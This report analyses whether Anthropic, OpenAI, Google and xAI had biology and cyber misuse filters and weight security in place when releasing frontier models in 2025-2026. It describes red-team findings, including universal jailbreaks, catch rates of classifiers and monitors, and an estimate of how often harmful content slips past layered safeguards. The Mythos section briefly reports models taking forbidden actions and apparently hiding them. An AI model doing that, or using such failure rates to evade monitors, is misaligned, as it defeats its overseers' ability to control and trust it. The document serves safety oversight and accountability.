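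If Greenblatt is right, the main misuse risk that May came from Sonnet 4, which users could reach without the new filters. A company that applies strong protections only to its best model relies on its ability to distinguish that model's capabilities from those of its other models. The distinction was reasonable here, because Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 4 on the virology tasks and in the testers' judgement, but that comparison did not show how far either model was from the threshold.

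### What was ready on the day

Anthropic had rehearsed the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they were running on Opus 4 from the day it launched. Without the filters, Opus 4 answered more of the simple harmful biology requests in Anthropic's tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, partly because it was more capable in biology. With the filters on, Anthropic blocked every harmful answer to those requests.

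The filters also blocked all the prompts or answers from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. On two public sets of virology and weapons-related questions, they blocked 72.3% and 64.6%. These lower rates may not be a flaw, because the sets exclude the most dangerous questions and a filter that blocked everything would have been useless to ordinary biologists.

Whether these measures met the ASL-3 standard depended on how strictly one read it. The standard required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely ways AI could help someone make such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading could require blocking less likely routes too or stopping every attempt, but argued that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit.

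That is a defensible reading, since no filter stops everything and the standard included procedures for fixing jailbreaks. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, and judged whether it had complied. It redacted the details of the attacks it was guarding against from its published argument, so outside experts could not check whether it had chosen the right ones.

Anthropic's own tests, like the filters, covered only biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration did the nuclear and radiological testing, and gave the company only general results and guidance.

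### The narrower security standard

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, eight days before the launch, and narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the direction of a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as anyone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The company still had to guard against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without such access.

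Greenblatt objected the day after the launch that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. The company had not said how many employees could get such access, and he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that a company could protect itself well against them without also aiming to be safe from its own staff. He also noted that ASL-3 security has to last until a model reaches the next threshold, by which time the weights would be far more valuable.

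Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological threat it was concerned about would require many people to get access to an unprotected model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to allow that. It also thought employees added little to the risk, because few of them would be able to steal the weights. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security concerned AI models that can do research. For that threshold, Anthropic mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not depend on theft.

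The first of these reasons is the weakest, because one thief who publishes the weights gives everybody an unprotected model. Anthropic considered that unlikely, partly because it expected to notice a public copy and have it shut down. On stolen accounts, Anthropic would presumably reply that outside criminals were still in scope, and that anyone using an employee's account needed a second person's approval to reach the weights. That control helps more against a hijacked account than against an employee whom colleagues trust.

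The timing of the change still needs explaining. If the security already met the old standard, Anthropic had no urgent need to change the standard before launch. If it did not, Anthropic may have been out of compliance between deciding that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and May 14. The policy did allow stopgaps, such as moving the weights to a small isolated network that met the standard, and Greenblatt accepted that the company might have used one. He considered the possible shortfall for Opus 4 minor, and was more concerned that outsiders could not find out whether there was one. Anthropic may also have noticed, while writing up its case for launch, that a footnote required more than it thought the threat justified. The public record is consistent with all of these explanations.

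Anthropic made the change public but did little to draw attention to it. On its policy page, the company called it "a minor revision, amending a footnote" and marked the new wording in a comparison with the previous version. On launch day, Anthropic also promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders, whom the revision had just excluded.

The "preliminary" limits on outgoing data are weaker evidence that the company was unready, because the written standard did not require such limits. The standard also required only plans for outside audits of how well the controls worked, so Anthropic could declare the standard met before those audits took place.

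### The promise to define the next level

Critics also accused Anthropic of dropping a 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". ASL-4 is the next level up, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. The promise was meant to ensure that the company never trained a model at one level without knowing what would count as the next. On the day of the launch, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the current policy did not fully define ASL-4. Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) argued that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

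Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed the meaning of the levels. After the article appeared, the company added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, noting that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission.

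The changelog supports Lovely on the main point. In its March 31, 2025 entry, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance. That was 52 days before the launch and more than five months after the revision that the spokesperson cited. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the short notice on its policy page, Anthropic described the March version as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not that it had dropped the old one. Lovely later amended the article to make clear that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a comparison document linked from the page.

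On the substance, Anthropic had kept part of the promise.

- **The threshold:** the March version defined the next biology threshold as the ability to lift a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team.
- **The tests:** Anthropic had no list of warning-sign tests in the policy, but it did test Opus 4 for the higher level. An expert spent two days on weapons design with the model and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On questions about creative biological engineering, it scored 0.45 against 0.41 for the older model, but the test had no passing score.
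- **The safeguards:** the company had not specified what ASL-4 protections would involve, and wrote only that it planned to do so in a later update.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the higher threshold, so the gaps probably made little difference to the safety of that release. They mattered more for the next release, because a company cannot finish planning protections it has not specified, and defences against state hackers take years to build. It is also hard to say whether Anthropic would have broken the original promise, because it never established that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. Activating safeguards as a precaution lets a company protect a model early, but leaves unclear whether it must now keep promises tied to crossing the threshold.

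### Theft exposure

No one could have misused Opus 4 through Anthropic's products before its release, but its weights existed earlier and were a possible target for theft. The model's training data included public web pages up to March 2025, so the finished weights can't be older than that. On May 22, the day Opus 4 launched, Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 security was in force. If the finished weights existed on March 1 and the controls took effect only on launch day, the weights went without the required security for 82 days. If the controls were in place before the model acquired the dangerous ability, there was no gap. An earlier, partly trained copy might already have had the ability, so the longest possible gap could be more than 82 days.

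The weights were under at least ASL-2 security throughout, and Anthropic was adding the new controls during those months. But ASL-2 is meant to stop opportunists, while the threshold exists because of the danger from capable criminals and terrorists.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model could have the dangerous ability for about a month under weaker security without anyone breaking a rule, because the rules applied from the company's decision about a model rather than from when it crossed the threshold. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If the security wasn't ready by then, the policy required the company to pause training of any model at least as capable and to use stopgaps or, failing that, delete the weights. Deciding in the spring to treat the next model as ASL-3 could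 shorten the period of weaker security, provided the controls were ready before the tests were finished.

The answer also depends on which potential thieves the safeguards had to stop. If Anthropic's assessment of its own controls is right, the weights had the required protection against outside criminals by launch day at the latest. The company did not claim that ASL-3 gave the required protection against employees who could get access to the weights. Under the wording in force until May 14, that gap may have continued after launch, but under the new wording it did not count.

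Anthropic has not published when a version of Opus 4 first scored high enough to cause concern, when the company decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, or when the new controls took effect. It also has not said how many employees were in the excluded group or whether it used any stopgap. With the first and third dates, outsiders could estimate to within a few weeks how long the model was exposed to theft. Publishing those dates now would be unlikely to help a thief, because that period is over.

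## Were OpenAI and Google ready when their models reached the same point in 2025?

OpenAI and Google both had misuse protections running when they released models that might have crossed the biology threshold, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google in August. OpenAI published measurements of how well its protections worked, and Google did not. Neither company gave evidence that criminals could not steal the weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model in July that scored far above human experts in virology, but took six weeks to publish anything about that ability or the filters against it.

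Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, developers had called their models safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might have dangerous biology abilities but were safe enough to release because of safeguards, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* by AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

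### OpenAI's forecast and its decision

In February 2025, in the system card for deep research, its web research tool, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On June 18, it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks, even if that meant delaying the release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features. It had already put early versions of its protections on existing models such as o3, which it still placed below High. Using them on o3 gave OpenAI a chance to improve the software and fix problems in its human review before it had to depend on either.

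On July 17, 29 days after the June forecast, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the agent as High although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been close to High, and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold even if no single one looked important.

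A company could not have built these safeguards in 29 days. OpenAI's work on biological and chemical risks went back more than a year, comparable to the 7 to 20 months Anthropic needed for its filters. The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not separate the time it spent on filters from the rest of that work. Its April 2025 framework also helped, because it committed the company to start on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

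### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

The question-based tests gave OpenAI little reason to think that the agent was much more dangerous than o3.

| Test | Human score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average: 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Median PhD scientist: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% | Best of OpenAI's models, but below both |
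| Hands-on knowledge of making biological weapons | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | Between the two |

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a clearer difference when it gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap overstates the agent's advantage on biology in general. On tasks that didn't need much searching, the agent was about as good as o3. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found that it was better than earlier models at citing obscure publications and could handle several steps of a project in a single request.

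SecureBio also ran into a problem that can make a test understate a model's abilities. Partway through, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, apparently because the product had changed. It then did worse than o3 on two sets of questions.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The High threshold concerns novices, who are less likely to notice such mistakes, but the experts worried about a resourceful novice willing to persist.

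OpenAI then ran a trial with novices, contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They spent at least a day getting to know ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes about producing a biological agent. They could use search engines but no AI model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent |
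|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7%, ± 4.3 points | 50.5%, ± 7.9 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8%, ± 7.4 points | 36.9%, ± 9.7 points |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the group averages. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. The published figures imply a gap of about 0.25 for abrin and almost none for anthrax. A gap of 0.6 is therefore unlikely, but a gap of 0.4 would fit the abrin result well.

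The trial is poor evidence of what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI ran it to test the safeguards on a pre-release version of the product, so the low scores could mean either that the agent lacked the relevant knowledge or that the safeguards blocked it. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial used Claude without its safeguards, so the two trials can't show which company's model was closer to the threshold.

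### How much the filters caught

Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's protections started with a written list of what to block. The list distinguishes help with weapons, detailed help with risky but possibly legitimate biology, and general scientific explanation. The safeguards then worked in four steps.

1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the agent to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers on risky biology.
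2. **Live monitoring.** A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model decided where the content fell on the list and whether the user could see it. These checks covered user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers, for all of the agent's traffic.
3. **Account enforcement.** Software and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, scanned conversations and banned offenders. In extreme cases OpenAI might tell the police.
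4. **Patching.** A team collected jailbreaks from social media, a reward programme and the company's own traffic, and fixed the weaknesses.

OpenAI published catch rates for the training and the live monitoring.

| Protection | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hard prompts from testers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe answers, against 77.9% for the older o4-mini |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers, against 90.5% for o4-mini |
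| Biology classifier | A sample resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of what it flagged was biology |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |

Combining these figures gives a rough idea of what would get through. On the hardest prompts, the model alone gave an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time. If the two monitors caught 96.0% × 83.8%, or 80.4%, of those answers, the share of hard prompts that got dangerous content past every protection would be

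12.1% × (100% − 80.4%) = 2.4%

That is about one prompt in 42, so someone who made 50 such requests would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But an attacker would need many answers, and each attempt gives the reviewers another chance to notice and ban the account.

The calculation assumes that the protections fail independently, which is optimistic. The same wording may get a harmful request past both the model and the monitor. The testing company FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three attacks that got past some of the protections but not all. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. But it found the agent's biology safeguards harder to get past than those of comparable models it had tested.

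OpenAI tested account enforcement by sending two days of its testers' traffic through the normal review process. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the company would notice someone who made many dangerous requests in a short time, but weaker evidence about someone who spread a few requests over months. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* expressed doubt that bans would work at all, because offenders could use several accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against people who came back under another account, but did not publish figures on how well they worked.

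Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs also tried to extract dangerous information. They submitted 179 conversations or groups of conversations, 16 of which scored above OpenAI's internal limits. Before release, OpenAI dealt with all 16 by changing the product or filters or by deciding that the content was permissible. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent was too cautious with harmless biology.

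The UK AI Security Institute found more serious weaknesses. Over four rounds, starting with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, its staff found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. They had help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including OpenAI's written policy and the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing, but had no results from that testing to report at launch. AI Lab Watch concluded that it was still unclear after the patches how hard it would be to find another weakness.

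OpenAI accepted that users might find new universal jailbreaks after release. It considered the remaining risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, offenders risked a ban, and the company expected to learn of public jailbreaks quickly and fix them. It also admitted that forbidden information might appear briefly in the visible summary of the agent's work before the monitor blocked the final answer. Its programme to give vetted scientists a less restricted version was not ready at launch, so legitimate biologists faced the same restrictions as everyone else.

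OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without the precautions, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The record supports the company's claim to have been ready on misuse, because the protections were running on the first day and OpenAI had fixed the serious weaknesses it knew about.

### OpenAI's security

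OpenAI gave much less evidence about its protections against theft, although its framework required High security while a model was still in development. OpenAI described that standard as a set of practices, such as strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and regular outside audits. Unlike Anthropic and RAND, it did not specify which attackers the practices should stop. An outsider with access could therefore check whether OpenAI had a particular control, but not whether its controls were strong enough.

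The system card's main paragraph on security mentions restricted access, hardened systems, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and teams that watch for intruders and disloyal staff. OpenAI had published much the same description in June, which suggests these controls existed at least a month before the release. OpenAI gave no test results and did not explicitly say it had met the High security standard.

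AI Lab Watch called the paragraph "vacuous." It thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its standard, but considered the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly prove otherwise. In the August comparison, it guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above RAND's SL2, and argued that models like these needed SL3 because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

OpenAI said it had activated the safeguards that go with a High model. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, had found them sufficient based on a longer internal report, which OpenAI did not publish in full because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details of particular defences, but it doesn't explain why the company could not say whether it had met its own standard or name the kinds of thieves it expected to stop, both of which Anthropic had done in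 May.

The agent may therefore never have been exposed to theft, or it may have been exposed until well after its release. Security mattered particularly for the version OpenAI had made for testing, which did not refuse requests, because a thief would not need to train the refusals away.

OpenAI may also have released a model past the threshold before July. AI Lab Watch argued that OpenAI had never shown that o3, which it released in April, was below the threshold. The agent did about as well as o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, so much of the company's reasoning for caution in July applied to o3 too. If o3 had crossed the threshold, users had access to it for about three months with only the early version of the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the agent was more useful to an attacker than o3 because it was better at searching and combining sources, and SecureBio's results support that.

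### Google's Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once, on August 1, 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model reached the alert threshold for "CBRN Uplift Level 1", the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not rule out that the model had also crossed the Level 1 threshold. It added protections as a precaution and said a final answer needed more study.

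The main evidence came from eight Google experts and seven outside experts, who used Deep Think to work through attacks that someone with few resources might attempt. They judged that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Deep Think also beat Google's earlier models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry in the model card. Other outside testers had only interim results at launch. They found that the model sometimes gave usable technical help but also made errors that only an expert would recognise, which would be a serious obstacle for a novice.

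Google DeepMind listed several protections that were in place at release. It had measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, and it limited how much each person could use the model. Software checked conversations afterwards and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists, and Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders. Testers tried to break the protections, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal argument that they were sufficient.

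Google did not report catch rates or how many attacks had succeeded. AI Lab Watch complained that the company had not even said that it used classifiers to block bad answers. Google's protections may well have been as strong as OpenAI's, but readers cannot compare the two from its model card.

Google was clearer about security. Its framework required RAND's SL2 at this threshold, and Google said it already met that level. By its own rules, its security against theft was therefore ready even if Deep Think had crossed the threshold. But RAND does not expect SL2 to stop criminal syndicates or terrorist groups. Anthropic required protection against such groups at a similar threshold, so Google's security could have counted as late under Anthropic's rules. AI Lab Watch found Google's SL2 claim credible but considered the level too low.

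In November 2025, Google said later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the threshold. If that is right, there was no lag in safeguards for this model, and the extra protections were unnecessary in hindsight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does not include the analysis, so outsiders cannot check it.

Google changed the threshold in September, between the two announcements. The earlier wording concerned a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties, while the new wording concerned the additional harm expected in the real world. Under the new wording, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. It scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and about the same on virology.

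Google DeepMind had evidence for its decision, although it looks odd for a more capable model to trigger fewer warnings. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, probably the mid-2025 trial that Hong and colleagues later published. A company that can redefine a threshold can also remove a warning by doing so, but Google DeepMind kept the precautionary protections on Gemini 3 Pro, so users' access to the model was still guarded under the new wording.

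### Grok 4, released before its safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, eight days before ChatGPT agent. At the launch, Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world* (2025). xAI did not publish a safety report. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out, the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but gave no results. Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks called the missing report "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would have shown a need for more safeguards.

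xAI published its first model card on August 20, 42 days after the release, and described biology as the area of highest concern. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology troubleshooting test through its business interface and 71% through its website, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On finding errors in biology protocols it scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, so the comparison with the experts is rough, but the gap is very large. xAI cautioned that these tests measure knowledge, and that a high score does not necessarily mean a higher risk.

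The card also described safeguards, including filters on all of xAI's products for critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. xAI gave Grok standing instructions to refuse clearly harmful requests and warned it about jailbreaks. With those instructions, Grok answered 0% of the harmful requests in xAI's tests, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and at most 1% when testers added jailbreaks. On that basis, xAI rated the overall risk of misuse as low.

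xAI did not say when it had switched the filters on. The best outside evidence is *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by a first-time contributor to the forum LessWrong who tested the model on July 10 and 11. According to a July 15 update to the post, simple keyword filters now blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm requests but did not stop any of the methods it described. Transformer reported that testers had obtained detailed instructions for making two nerve agents from Grok 4. Because those findings concern chemical weapons, they show weak safeguards but don't establish how much Grok would have told someone planning a biological attack.

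If the July 15 update is right, users had Grok 4 for up to six days without the filters. If the keyword filters were inadequate and better ones arrived only with the model card, the gap was up to 42 days. The standing instructions against misuse may have come later still, since *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another LessWrong post, dates them to late August. AI Lab Watch reported that the model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin even after the card came out, but acknowledged that xAI might have intended the filters to be narrow.

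xAI may not have broken its own rules by releasing Grok 4. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company published its risk framework at the same time as the model card. But xAI had decided that the model's biology ability justified special filters, and nothing it has published shows that they were in place on July 9.

The card does not cover the security of the model's weights. xAI claimed elsewhere that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor", which AI Lab Watch called very implausible. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. This did not involve model weights, but it counts somewhat against xAI's claim.

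### Later models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all activated safeguards as a precaution, have kept them on their later top models. Anthropic did so with Opus 4's successors and Google with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI also treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as possibly dangerous in biology.

xAI has become more open since Grok 4. In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described the refusal policy and its effect on harmful requests. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explained that the company trained its input filters on both artificial and real conversations and used Grok to attack them. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company was assessing weapons-related abilities under a published framework. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on biological and chemical abilities and safeguards, and xAI now says that it tests a model's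 biology ability and checks its safeguards before release.

In the table below, a first warning is the company's earliest public statement that it expected or suspected a dangerous biology ability.

| Developer and model | First warning | Activation | What the evidence showed | Safeguards live at release | Gaps admitted or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 22, 2025, on release | Could not rule out the threshold; 2.53 times the control group's score in a small planning trial | Classifier guards, monitoring, patching, ASL-3 security | Admitted: data limits still preliminary. Alleged: security standard narrowed eight days earlier |
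| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | February 2025, with deep research; firmer forecast on June 18 | July 17, 2025, on release | No definitive evidence; similar to o3 on most tests, better when searching helped | Refusal training, two live monitors, account bans, patching | Admitted: unknown jailbreaks possible. Alleged: unclear whether security met the High standard; o3 never ruled out |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 | August 1, 2025, on release | Alert threshold reached; Google later placed the model below the full threshold | Measures to block answers, usage limits, later review, account bans, SL2 security | Admitted: final assessment unfinished at release. Alleged: almost no detail on safeguards; SL2 too weak |
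| xAI, Grok 4 | August 20, 2025, 42 days after release | Not published; an outside tester saw simple filters by July 15 | Virology score of 60% to 71%, against 22.1% for experts | Not documented at release on July 9 | Alleged: early filters easy to get past; no safety report; security claim implausible |

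## What can a developer do when the safeguards are not ready?

The companies that activated biology safeguards as a precaution in 2025 had filters running on release day. In 2026, new models became very good at hacking, and Anthropic had such a model months before it had filters it trusted. A developer in that position has several options, but most of them don't protect the model from theft.

| Option | Effect on misuse exposure | Effect on theft exposure | Example from 2026 |
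|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | None for models already on sale | Prevents it if training stops before the crossing | OpenAI paused some work on Astra |
| Hold back release | Ends it | None | Claude Mythos Preview until April 7 |
| Release to vetted users | Limits it to those users and anyone who gets in through them | None | Claude Mythos Preview from April 7 |
| Release with temporary measures | Reduces it, at a cost to legitimate users | None | Claude Fable 5 |
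| Remove the dangerous ability | Ends it | Ends it, unless a thief can train the ability back in | No clear public example |
| Withdraw a released model | Ends it from that day | None | Claude Fable 5, June 12 to July 1 |
| Lock down the weights | None | Shortens it | OpenAI tightened controls on Astra |
| Delete the weights | Ends it | Ends it, unless somebody has already copied them | No public example |

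### What the policies say about the meantime

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model over the biology threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve stopgaps that gave the same assurance as the full standard but were quicker to set up. Stopgaps against misuse included blocking answers, switching to a weaker model for the risky subject and making the monitoring more sensitive. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a safer one, or delete the weights if the problem was security.

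Anthropic left this clause out of version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, including temporary ones, generally in its next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, so the public might not learn of a gap until half a year after it opened. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it makes no such promise about temporary ones. Since April 2026, it has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, though it has dropped its general promise to do so.

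OpenAI's framework, by contrast, fixes the stage at which each protection must be ready.

| Area | Required at the High level | Rule at the Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls during development; misuse safeguards before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company | The same |
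| Self-improvement | Security controls during development | The same |

Under these rules, OpenAI can delay releasing a model at the High level until its misuse filters are ready. Late security is a bigger problem because OpenAI requires security controls during training, so delaying release does not meet the requirement. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.

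Six of the twelve developer frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 gave conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon's, Naver's and xAI's covered only deployment, Magic's and NVIDIA's covered only development, and Cohere's covered neither. Anthropic's was one of the six, but METR reviewed version 2.2 of it.

### Stopping training

Stopping training prevents a model from becoming more dangerous. Pausing before the model crosses the threshold also lengthens the warning time, but it leaves computers idle, delays the product and lets rivals who carry on gain ground. A pause does not make an existing model safer, because its weights still exist and customers can still use it.

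The nearest public example is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which covered only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the company's new controls. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient 26 days after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. Securing the weights against the strongest states would take years, so a company that stopped training until it had such security would give up much more.

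### Holding back release

A company can prevent outsiders from misusing a model by not releasing it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, on its own in major operating systems and web browsers during testing. Staff began using an early version widely on February 24, 2026, and the company announced a limited release 42 days later, on April 7. It released a version with strong safeguards to the public on June 9.

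One can estimate the effect of the delay by assuming that the model already had its dangerous abilities on February 24 and that the filters were ready on June 9.

| Possible date of public release | Misuse exposure | Days on which a thief could have tried to steal the weights before June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | 105 days | 105 |
| April 7 | 63 days | 105 |
| June 9 (the actual date) | 0 days | 105 |

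The last column is the same in every row because the weights were on Anthropic's servers whichever date it chose. Only better security would have reduced the risk of theft. Anthropic judged that its protections for Mythos Preview met or exceeded ASL-3, a standard it does not design to stop state hackers who target the company. Those hackers would obviously want a model that can break into operating systems.

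A developer that holds a model back from release still faces risks from using it internally. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, its first such review. In rare cases, the company has seen its models take clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, apparently try to hide them.

Anthropic had made no promise that required it to hold Mythos back. It wrote in the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2.2 had listed hacking only as an ability to keep assessing, and mentioned phased release as something to consider. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi counts Mythos as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely.

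When a developer withholds a model, people who would have used it well lose its benefits. By June, Mythos Preview had helped a limited group of organisations find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Those flaws would have stayed hidden for longer if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

### Releasing only to vetted users

Anthropic gave that limited group, about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, access in April so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

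Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber abilities, so the programme's two hundred organisations were at most 0.2% of them. The company wanted to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but wrote that this would take highly robust safeguards against hacking, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. The safeguards would have to stop attackers while still letting defenders work.

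Vetting also works only if every system that gives access to the model is secure. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got into Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported on April 23, citing Bloomberg, that one of them worked for a contractor, that the group had used the model continuously since its release, and that it still had access. It had apparently not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the intrusion affected its core systems. The group did not copy the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. A malicious group with the same access could have had about two weeks to use the most capable hacking model then known.

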